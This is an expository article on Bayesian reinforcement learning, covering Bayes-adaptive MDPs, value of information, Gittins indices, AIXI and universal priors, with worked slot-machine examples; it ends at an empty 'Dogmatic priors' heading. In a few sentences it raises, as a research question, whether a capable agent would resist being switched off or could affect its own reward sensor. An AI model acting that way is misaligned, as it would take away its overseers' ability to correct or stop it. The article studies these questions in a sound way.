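# Bayesian reinforcement learning as a model of agent behaviour, and what it implies for safety

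## Agents, environments and beliefs

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it does not know how its world works. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, a robot, anything that chooses actions) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each way the world might work, revises these beliefs as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) surveys the algorithms built on this idea. It lists as a major advantage that the approach gives a principled way to make a choice every reinforcement learner faces, between using what it already knows (exploitation) and trying something that may bring less reward now but teach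 it more (exploration).

A program plays a slot machine with two levers. Each pull pays either one coin or nothing. The program knows that the right lever pays out half the time. The left lever's payout rate is either 80% or 20%, and nothing on the machine shows which.

### Actions, rewards and policies

At each time step, the agent takes an *action*, here a pull on one of the levers, and receives an *observation* and a *reward*. The reward is a number, here 1 for a coin and 0 for none. The slot machine agent observes only the coin, whereas a robot can observe more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets, and whose observations are readings from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal.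 The *history* is the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or a distribution over actions, for every possible history. "Always pull left" is a policy, and so is "pull left until the first blank, then pull right for ever". An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward for every history and action. The Greek letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. If the program always pulls left and the lever is generous, the history "coin, coin, blank" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128.

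These definitions separate the agent from the environment, with only actions, observations and rewards passing between them. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It is accurate for a chess program but often false for a machine in the physical world, whose computer is part of that world. The inaccuracy matters once the agent's actions can affect its own reward sensor or code.

### Discounting and value

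An agent that runs forever could collect infinite total reward under many different policies, so we could not rank those policies by their totals. *Discounting* avoids this by giving the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, where the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a coin now.

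The *effective horizon* expresses the same thing as a length of time. It is the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. A geometric discounter's horizon stays the same as it ages. But if step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, an agent at step $t$ has to look about $99t$ steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, so it grows more patient with age. In Leike's set-up, the weight of a step does not depend on when the agent considers it. The agent therefore gives step 1,000 the same weight at step 5 as at step 500, and a plan that was best at the start stays best as it unfolds.

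The *value* of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect in a given environment, after a given history:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h, \pi, \nu\right]}{\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} + \dots}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\nu$ the environment, $h$ the history before step $t$, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value. The denominator is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range. "Always pull left" has a value of 0.8 if the lever is generous and 0.2 if it is stingy. "Always pull right" has a value of 0.5 in both cases. The optimal policy for an environment is the one with the highest value there, and finding it when the environment is known is a planning problem. Reinforcement learning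 is harder because the agent has to find out which environment it is in, and the rewards it receives while learning already count.

### States, visible and hidden

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a restricted kind of environment, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In an MDP the agent observes a *state*, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action, not on anything earlier. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use an online shop as their running example. The state is the customer's age, cart contents and willingness to go on shopping. The action is the advertisement the shop displays, and the customer's response moves the process to a new state. If the shop knows the probability of each response, it can compute the best advertising policy by standard methods. If it doesn't, it has to learn the probabilities from customers, and will show some poor advertisements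 while it learns. The slot machine is the simplest case, an MDP with a single state, known as a bandit problem (after "one-armed bandit").

Often the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a person in a supermarket can't see which groceries are missing at home. A *partially observable* MDP models this with a hidden state and observations that give the agent evidence about it. The agent then needs memory, which it can compress into a probability for each hidden state, updated after every observation. Partial observability is not much of a restriction if there can be infinitely many states because, as Leike points out, the entire history can always be treated as the state.

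### Bayes' rule on two slot machines

Suppose that the program begins with a probability of one half for each kind of left lever. These starting weights are its *prior*. It pulls left and gets a coin. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each candidate by the probability that this candidate gave to what happened, and divides by the overall probability of what happened:

$$w(\nu \mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

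where $e$ is the new observation and reward, and $w(\nu)$ the weight of candidate $\nu$. A coin had probability 0.8 under "generous" and 0.2 under "stingy", so its overall probability was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The weight of "generous" becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. This is the *posterior*, and it serves as the prior for the next pull.

| Results on the left lever | Weight of "generous" | Weight of "stingy" | Chance of a coin on the next left pull |
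|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| coin | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| coin, coin | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| coin, blank | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from the *mixture* ξ, the average of all candidate environments weighted by the agent's beliefs. Aslanides (2016) notes in *AIXIJS* that ξ is itself an environment, because it gives a probability for the next observation and reward after any history and action. In the mixture, a coin on one pull raises the chance of a coin on the next from 0.50 to 0.68, even though neither candidate lever has any memory, because ξ includes the agent's own learning as if it were a feature of the environment.

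This lets a single definition cover both collecting reward and learning about the environment. A *Bayes-optimal agent* follows a policy with the highest value in ξ. The value of any fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates, so before the first pull "always left" and "always right" are both worth 0.5. A player who knew which kind of machine it was would get 0.8 on a generous machine and 0.5 on a stingy one, or 0.65 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent can beat 0.5 by changing levers in response to what it sees, but it can't reach 0.65 because it has to pull at least once before it learns anything. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) gives the general form of this limit, which is that a Bayesian agent can expect at most what a fully informed one would get. The two are equal, for instance, when the prior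 puts all its weight on the true environment.

### Regret, realizability and traps

*Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than a stated reference policy, usually the best policy for the true environment. A program that pulls the right lever a hundred times on a generous machine has an expected regret of 30 coins. One that tries a stingy left lever ten times and then pulls only the right lever has an expected regret of 3 coins, however long it plays. Theorists mostly ask whether regret is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

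Guarantees for Bayesian agents nearly always rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability. Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. Aslanides says people informally call this "Bayes Hell" when the excluded hypothesis is the true one. If the left lever pays half the time, neither of the program's two hypotheses is right, and its belief swings back and forth between them without settling.

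When realizability holds, Leike shows that the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges, with probability one, to the true value. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies the agent doesn't follow. For example, an agent that always pulls the right lever will predict its own reward perfectly but learn nothing about the left lever.

Suppose there is also a third lever, which on some machines permanently jams the mechanism. The agent is then in a *trap*, a situation from which it can never regain good reward, whatever it does. Its regret grows by the same amount at every later step, and no policy can guarantee sublinear regret in environments that may contain traps. Leike contrasts this with the Atari video games on which researchers were testing learning algorithms at the time. An agent that loses a game starts again from the beginning, so it has little reason to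 be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again, which is a serious problem for an algorithm that learns about bad states only by visiting them.

*Ergodicity* is the assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other, which excludes traps. It has a stronger and a weaker version. In the formal definitions in Leike's thesis, an environment is ergodic if the agent gets from any state to any other under every policy, and "weakly communicating" if, for each pair of states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. The weaker condition is enough for recovery, and it fits the informal gloss given elsewhere in the thesis, that the agent can recover from any mistake. Much of the standard theory of MDPs assumes one or the other, but neither is safe to assume in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

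### From adaptive control to universal agents

In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996), Duff and Barto trace the Bayesian treatment of sequential decisions to a 1959 paper on adaptive control by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. Duff and Barto give the example of a player who has two biased coins and twenty flips to divide between them, and who wants as many heads as possible. Knowing which coin is better matters to the player only to the extent that it produces more heads within those twenty flips. Bellman and Kalaba treated what the decision-maker knows as part of the state, so that ordinary planning methods apply to the physical situation and the decision-maker's information together. J. J. Martin covered the subject at book length in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967).

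In principle, the exploration dilemma had a solution decades before anyone could use it, because the number of pairs of state and belief grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Researchers therefore looked for special cases and shortcuts. Bandit problems have an efficient exact solution, which John Gittins published in the 1970s. For general MDPs, Duff's University of Massachusetts thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), studied computational procedures for solving the belief-augmented problems that Bellman and Kalaba had described. The thesis calls these problems Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes.

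The agents in all of this work know the form of their world and lack only some of its probabilities. In 2000 Marcus Hutter removed that limit with an agent called AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, with more prior weight on those with shorter programs, and it acts Bayes-optimally. Hutter's theory assumes neither visible states nor ergodicity, but nobody can run the agent because its prior and its policy are both incomputable.

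The ideal Bayesian agent cannot be built, but safety researchers study it because it is exactly specified. Once the hypotheses, the prior and the discounting are fixed, what a reward maximiser of unlimited ability would do under uncertainty is a mathematical question. For example, it is hard to settle by intuition whether a sufficiently capable agent would resist being switched off, but researchers can restate the claim as one about Bayes-optimal policies in a class of environments and look for a proof or a counterexample.

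The same precision has already undermined some claims made for AIXI itself. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one. Leike then proved that, over all computable environments, *every* policy is Pareto optimal, including hopeless ones, so the property is no reason to prefer AIXI. If a rival supposedly dominates a policy, the two must differ at some history, where the policy is more likely than the rival to take some action. Some computable environment leads to exactly that history, then gives full reward forever after that action and nothing forever after any other. The policy does better than the rival in that environment, so the rival does not dominate it.

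Leike recommends treating AIXI as a descriptive model of a very capable learner, not as a blueprint for one. The model leaves out how the learner learns and how much computation it has available. By 2016, as Leike acknowledged, neural networks easily outperformed the practical approximations of AIXI. Whether a theorem about the idealised agent applies to a trained network depends on how closely the network's behaviour matches the ideal agent's, which has to be tested empirically.

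## How a Bayes-optimal agent chooses its actions

Bellman and Kalaba's idea of treating an agent's knowledge as part of the state leads to a procedure for finding a Bayes-optimal policy, which the definition alone does not provide. Including knowledge in the state turns a problem with unknown probabilities into a larger one, the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, in which every probability is known.

### Adding the belief to the state

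A player at a slot machine is always in the same physical state, but ought to act differently after ten blanks than after ten coins. A rule that depends only on the physical state can't do this. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) notes that the best policy is Markov in the pair of state and belief, but not in the physical state alone, because what the agent knows depends on past transitions. The belief $b$ gives the agent's current weight $b(\nu)$ for each candidate environment $\nu$. The pair $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the physical state, is usually called a *hyper-state*.

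Next come the probabilities of moving between hyper-states. Suppose that the agent is in state $s$, holds belief $b$ and takes action $a$. The probability of the next state $s'$ and reward $r$ comes from the mixture, with the current belief as the weights:

$$P_b(s', r \mid s, a) = \sum_\nu b(\nu)\, \nu(s', r \mid s, a)$$

The expected reward $R_b(s,a)$ is an average of the same kind. If the candidates form a continuum, the sums become integrals. Once the agent has seen $s'$ and $r$, Bayes' rule determines its next belief $b'$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore writes the transition as a product of two factors. The first is the averaged probability of the outcome, and the second is 1 for the belief that Bayes' rule produces and 0 for every other belief.

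Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a cancer patient in remission. Without treatment, the patient may stay in remission, relapse slowly or relapse aggressively before the next visit, and the doctor doesn't know how likely each outcome is. The doctor's belief consists of three counts, one per outcome, and the predicted probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. With counts of 5, 1 and 0, the predicted chance of a slow relapse is 1 in 6. If the patient then relapses slowly, the second count goes up by one and the prediction becomes 2 in 7. The count of 0 is risky because it gives an aggressive relapse no chance. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, so three whole numbers can represent a probability distribution over infinitely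 many possible environments.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues reach the same result by starting from partially observable MDPs instead. They treat the unknown probabilities as a hidden part of the state, and the agent holds a belief about them as it would about any other hidden part.

### The Bellman equation

Nothing in $P_b$ or $R_b$ refers to the true environment μ. Both follow from the prior and Bayes' rule, so the agent can calculate them before it has taken a single action, and it can use the planning methods that work for any known MDP. These rest on the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. For the Bayes-adaptive MDP it is

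$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,r} P_b(s', r \mid s,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief that results from seeing $s'$ and $r$ after action $a$. (The equation omits the division that kept values between 0 and 1, which makes no difference to which action is best.) The value of a hyper-state is the reward the agent expects now plus the discounted value of wherever it ends up, for the action that makes this total largest.

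An ordinary MDP has the same equation with $V^*(s')$ in place of $V^*(s',b')$. The extra $b'$ produces exploration. An informative action leads to hyper-states in which the agent knows more and can choose better, and their value includes this improvement in the same units as immediate reward. The agent therefore needs no separate rule for when to explore, such as a schedule of random actions or a bonus for novelty. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown environment "is the optimal policy of the BAMDP" (Bayes-adaptive MDP).

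Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that any reinforcement learning algorithm, however it works inside, maps histories to actions, so it is a policy in this larger MDP. The optimal policy there is the best learning algorithm for a given prior. Cleynen and colleagues divide the work into two phases. First the decision-maker solves the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which settles its whole strategy for learning before it observes any real transitions. Then it acts, keeps count of what happens, and looks up the best action for the current counts.

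### A known arm and an unknown arm

One example is a machine with two levers, or arms. Arm A pays 0.55 of a coin on every pull. Arm B pays one coin with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The agent doesn't know $p$, and its prior is uniform between 0 and 1. It has a fixed number of pulls and doesn't discount future rewards.

With one pull left, B's expected payment is 0.5, so the agent takes A.

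With two pulls left, the agent has to work out what it would believe after trying B. A coin multiplies the weight of each possible $p$ by $p$ itself, which changes the density from 1 to $2p$ and raises B's expected payment to $\int_0^1 2p^2\,dp = 2/3$. A blank lowers it to 1/3, by symmetry. So after a coin the agent would use its last pull on B, and after a blank it would go back to A. Trying B first is worth

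$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 1.108$$

If the agent pulls A first, it learns nothing, its last pull is worth 0.55, and the total is 1.10. So the agent tries B first, even though B has the lower expected payment.

For three pulls, the same calculation works backwards from the last pull. The remaining two pulls are worth 1.35 if the first pull of B gives a coin and 1.10 if it gives a blank. Pulling B first is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725.

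| Pulls left | A every time | B first, then the best choice | Gain from trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.725 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 2.342 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 6.091 | 0.591 |

### The value of information

With two pulls left, trying B lowers the agent's expected payment on the first pull by 0.05 but raises it on the last pull from 0.55 to 0.608. The expected gain from the information is therefore 0.058, slightly more than the loss.

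Lidayan and colleagues define the *value of information* in a history as how much it raises the optimal agent's expected return from its current physical state, compared with having only its initial beliefs there. In the example, with one pull remaining, a coin from B is worth 0.667 − 0.55 = 0.117 and a blank is worth nothing. The average of the two is the 0.058 above. The blank shifts the agent's belief as far as the coin does, but has no value because the agent would have pulled A anyway. Information is valuable in advance only if some possible result would change what the agent does. An optimal explorer therefore ignores much of what it could find out. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that optimal exploration doesn't reduce uncertainty about irrelevant parts of the world.

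The cancer example may be a case of this. Cleynen and colleagues found that the best policy is to treat as soon as a relapse appears, whether the doctor knows the relapse probabilities or has to learn them.

If the agent learned $p$ exactly before its last pull, it would take B whenever $p$ is above 0.55 and A otherwise, and its expected payment would rise by 0.101. This gain is the *value of perfect information*, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe as an upper bound on what one step of exploration can be worth. A single pull of B provides a little more than half of this gain.

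The table shows that the result depends strongly on the horizon. The agent gives up 0.05 once, but it can use what it learns on every later pull. On the last pull, it has no later use for information, so it takes the arm with the higher expected payment. Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a certain reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush reduces its reward by 5. The bush is usually empty, but one time in ten it is a richer source of food. If the caterpillar is patient enough, the Bayes-optimal policy is to check the bush, then stay if there is food and otherwise return to the weed for good. If it discounts heavily, the optimal policy is to stay on the weed.

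The agent's choice also depends on how spread out its belief about B is. With two pulls left, it would try B if B were untested, with an expected payment of 0.5. If B has already given one coin and one blank, its expected payment is again 0.5, but the agent takes A with two pulls left. Its belief is now narrower, so another coin would raise B's expected payment only to 0.6. Trying B is then worth 1.075, less than the 1.10 from A.

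Many practical algorithms handle exploration separately, by adding a bonus to the reward for visiting unfamiliar states or for being surprised. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this bonus changes the reward function, so the agent is no longer solving the original task, and that a bonus that never fades can pull the trained policy away from the optimal one. In the standard example, an agent with a bonus for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random, because the next picture is always a surprise. For a Bayes-optimal agent, the pictures have zero value of information because they don't help it earn reward.

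Lidayan and colleagues prove that some bonuses leave the best learning algorithm unchanged, namely those of the form $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$, where $\phi$ is a score for the history so far. If $\phi$ is bounded, this is because the terms cancel in pairs in the discounted sum over the agent's whole life, leaving only the starting score, which no action can affect. Such a bonus may help a learner that plans badly, but it doesn't help a Bayes-optimal agent.

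### Planning as if the belief were fixed

An agent can plan with much less computation by averaging the candidate environments once, using its current belief, and treating the average as the truth. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, describe this as planning in the *mean MDP*, which fixes the belief during planning. This takes less computation because the mean MDP has only as many states as the original problem. The agent still updates its belief as it acts, and then plans again.

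The mean MDP and the mixture ξ are averages under the same weights, and they give the same probabilities for the next step but different probabilities for sequences. Both give B a probability of 0.5 of paying a coin on the next pull. In the mean MDP the pulls are independent, so two coins in a row have probability 1/4. In the mixture a first coin makes a second more likely, so the probability is $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$. A planner that uses the mean MDP therefore doesn't account for what it will learn from future pulls.

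In the example, this planner compares 0.5 with 0.55 and pulls A. Since A is fully known, the pull teaches it nothing, so it keeps pulling A however many pulls it has. Over ten pulls, it gives up 0.591 coins in expectation. If B actually pays 90% of the time, the planner earns on average 350 fewer coins over a thousand pulls than it would by pulling B. If A paid only 0.45, the planner would start with B and learn something by accident.

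For this reason, algorithms that plan in the mean MDP usually add something to make the agent explore. In Ma and Lee's algorithm, the planner uses a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the state and action. The more uncertain the agent is, the more weight the uncertainty term gets. Thompson sampling, another popular shortcut, draws one candidate at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

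### What Bayes-optimality guarantees

A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments, and Lidayan and colleagues show that the same holds for its expected return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. So no policy, however it learns, has a higher average return under the agent's prior than the Bayes-optimal policy. This guarantee covers only the average over the environments the agent considers possible, not the return in the one it is actually in.

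In the example with two pulls, if B's true payout rate is $p$, the policy "try B, and stay with it only after a coin" earns $p^2 + 0.45p + 0.55$ coins on average. This is more than the 1.10 from always pulling A exactly when $p$ is above 0.55. The prior gives that a probability of only 45%, so the Bayes-optimal choice is more likely than not to do worse than always pulling A. It does better when averaged over the prior because its gains can be larger than its losses: it earns 2 coins if B always pays and 0.55 if B never pays.

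The agent can also miss the better arm. With ten pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy permanently abandons B if the first pull is a blank. If B's true rate is 80%, this happens one time in five, and the agent then collects 4.95 coins on average, where it could have expected 8 from B. Its choices are still Bayes-optimal. The same standard applies when a trial can do permanent damage, and the expected future losses are included in the average.

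How much the guarantee matters depends on where the prior comes from. Lidayan and colleagues treat the prior as the actual distribution of tasks the agent will meet, such as a collection of mazes or video games. The average is then an objective fact about performance over many tasks. For an agent in a single world, the prior expresses only the agent's uncertainty, and an observer with different beliefs can reasonably judge that the same policy is poor.

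Other algorithms have guarantees that don't rely on averaging over a prior. Ma and Lee prove that, in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, the regret of their method over long runs is, with high probability, close to the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. However, they measure regret at each step against the best the agent could still do from the state it has reached, so regret doesn't include the damage from earlier actions that ruined its prospects.

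### Why exact planning is intractable

Solving the Bellman equation requires a value for every hyper-state the agent might reach, and in principle each possible history could lead to a different belief.

The two-arm example is manageable because the order of the results doesn't matter. At each step the agent can pull A, get a coin from B or get a blank from B, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible histories after nine pulls. But the agent's belief depends only on the numbers of coins and blanks from B, so there are only 55 different beliefs. Each further unknown arm adds two counts. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) considers three treatments and a discount factor of 0.9, for which the calculation has to cover at least 100 steps. Over 100 steps, the six counts for the three treatments have about 1.7 billion possible combinations.

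In an MDP, the agent also has to learn how its actions move it between states. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of reachable hyper-states after $t$ steps at $|S|^t$ if any state can follow any other, where $|S|$ is the number of physical states. With ten physical states, the agent could reach 10²⁰ hyper-states after twenty steps.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of hyper-states. The cancer model has 82 physical states and a horizon of 50 visits. Cleynen and colleagues treat only the three probabilities for a patient in remission as unknown, which gives around 11 million hyper-states. If every transition were unknown, their general upper bound of $|S| \times H^{|S|^2|A|}$, where $H$ is the horizon and $|A|$ the number of actions, would have nearly 23,000 digits. They approximated the optimal policy by simulation even for the smaller version.

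Gittins's solution for bandit problems avoids this growth. He proved that an agent with geometric discounting and no final step can give each arm a single number, its *index*, and always pull the arm with the highest one. The index is the best ratio the arm can offer of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time, over all rules for when to stop pulling it:

$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]}$$

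Here $\tau$ is the stopping time. The same ratio explains the choice with two pulls left. The best rule for B is to stop after a blank, which yields 0.833 coins over an average of 1.5 pulls, or 0.556 per pull, just above the 0.55 from A. Because the agent can calculate each index separately, the work no longer grows exponentially with the number of arms. The theorem requires that arms don't change while the agent isn't pulling them. A general MDP can break this condition, because one action can change what all the others lead to.

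*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports exact Bayes-optimal solutions for much larger two-armed problems than researchers commonly believed feasible. But this doesn't carry over to environments with many states. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe the general problem as solvable in theory but often intractable in practice. Their planner samples possible futures and computes hyper-states only as needed.

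Looking only a few steps ahead also reduces computation, but it makes the agent explore too little. With ten pulls left, a planner that looks one pull ahead takes A every time. One that looks two pulls ahead calculates a gain of 0.008 from trying B, when the true gain is 0.591. Exploring gives up reward immediately and most of the benefit comes later, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead counts all of the loss but misses most of the benefit.

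## How the prior decides what the agent explores and when it stops

A Bayes-optimal agent tries an unfamiliar action only if its prior makes the likely gain outweigh the likely loss. In the examples so far, the prior covered two kinds of lever or a single unknown payout rate. Hutter's AIXI has a prior over every environment that a computer program could simulate. For an agent that only predicts, the details of such a broad prior mostly stop mattering once enough evidence comes in. But an agent that acts also decides which evidence it gets, so two versions of AIXI with different priors can behave differently forever.

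### AIXI and the universal prior

The *universal prior* gives more weight to simpler environments, so it needs a measure of simplicity. This comes from a *universal Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on the chosen machine. The mixture is then

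$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t)$$

where $a_k$ is the action at step $k$ and $e_k$ the observation and reward that follow. The double bar means that the environment takes the actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the observations and rewards. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight.

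Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a second way to build the mixture, by feeding the machine random bits as its program. Each $n$-bit program has probability $2^{-n}$, and $\xi$ is the total probability of the programs that would produce the observed history. The two versions are equivalent up to constant factors. They also use "universal" more broadly, for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight.

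AIXI takes the action with the highest value in this mixture. In the form used by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, its choice at step $t$, after history $h$, is

$$a_t^* = \lim_{m \to \infty} \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k \right] \xi(e_t \dots e_m \mid h, a_t \dots a_m)$$

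The bracket is the discounted reward of one possible future up to step $m$, and the last factor is the probability of that future given the planned actions. Each sum averages over what the agent might observe next, and each maximum picks the best action for the history the agent would have by then. The limit extends the plan indefinitely. This is the Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive MDP written out in full, with the history in place of the belief.

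No computer can carry out this calculation, but researchers still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### What the agent is certain to learn

The universal prior works very well for pure prediction. If a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to a different universal machine changes that complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines, so the choice of machine affects only a limited number of predictions.

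For AIXI, this guarantee holds only for the policy it follows, so it can perfectly predict the results of the actions it takes and still act badly.

A stronger requirement is that the agent should eventually act as well as possible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of it. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class, the gap

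$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$$

approaches zero with probability one. Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, and $V_\mu^*$ is the best value any policy could achieve from that history on. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if only the running average of the gap over all steps so far approaches zero.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality with two levers that give a reward with probability 2/3 and 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of choosing the better lever to approach one, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls on it approach one. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better one otherwise, is therefore weakly but not strongly optimal. Both definitions compare the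 agent with the best policy from its current history, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy them.

Some Bayes-optimal agents meet even the strong requirement. Leike and Hutter cite a result from Hutter's 2005 book for agents whose hypotheses are all ergodic MDPs and whose effective horizon grows without limit, as it does when step $k$ has weight $1/k^2$. Such an agent can recover from any mistake, and the reward it gives up to run a test becomes an ever smaller share of the future reward that depends on the test. The result requires all the hypotheses to be ergodic, not just the true environment. AIXI has no such guarantee even when the true environment is ergodic, because its prior also includes environments with traps.

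### An agent that rationally stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too soon. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

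Taking action 0 forever has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 at step 0 and it works, the agent can stay with it and the value is 1. If it fails, the agent loses one step's reward and the value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. So the trial is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

and the agent should explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and Bayes' rule raises the probability that action 1 will never pay to 102/103. Another trial, at any later time, is worth at most

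$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 = 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. Taking action 0 gives the agent no evidence about action 1, so its belief stays where it is and it never tries action 1 again.

A trial is worthwhile to the agent only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, and a failure at step 9 or later puts the chance permanently below that. A more patient agent explores for longer but also stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance has to be above 1 in 101, and a failure at step 99 or later puts it permanently below that.

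If action 1 actually starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will collect 0.5 per step forever when it could collect 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. But it has reasoned correctly, and realizability holds because the prior gave the true environment a nonzero probability, about one in two million.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over all computable environments, including AIXI, is asymptotically optimal in all of them, even in the weak sense. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, when its beliefs still come mostly from its prior. If it then stops exploring, it never gets the evidence that would correct those beliefs.

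Aslanides and colleagues observed something similar in simulations. Their agents searched a 10 × 10 maze for a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75, and effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. How much they explored depended on what they were uncertain about. Agents that knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's location stayed at the dispenser once they found it. Agents that were also unsure about the walls and the number of dispensers explored more, and might leave one dispenser to look for a better one.

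These runs are only weak evidence about ideal agents because the planner looked six steps ahead, and such short planning reduces exploration under any prior.

### Dogmatic priors

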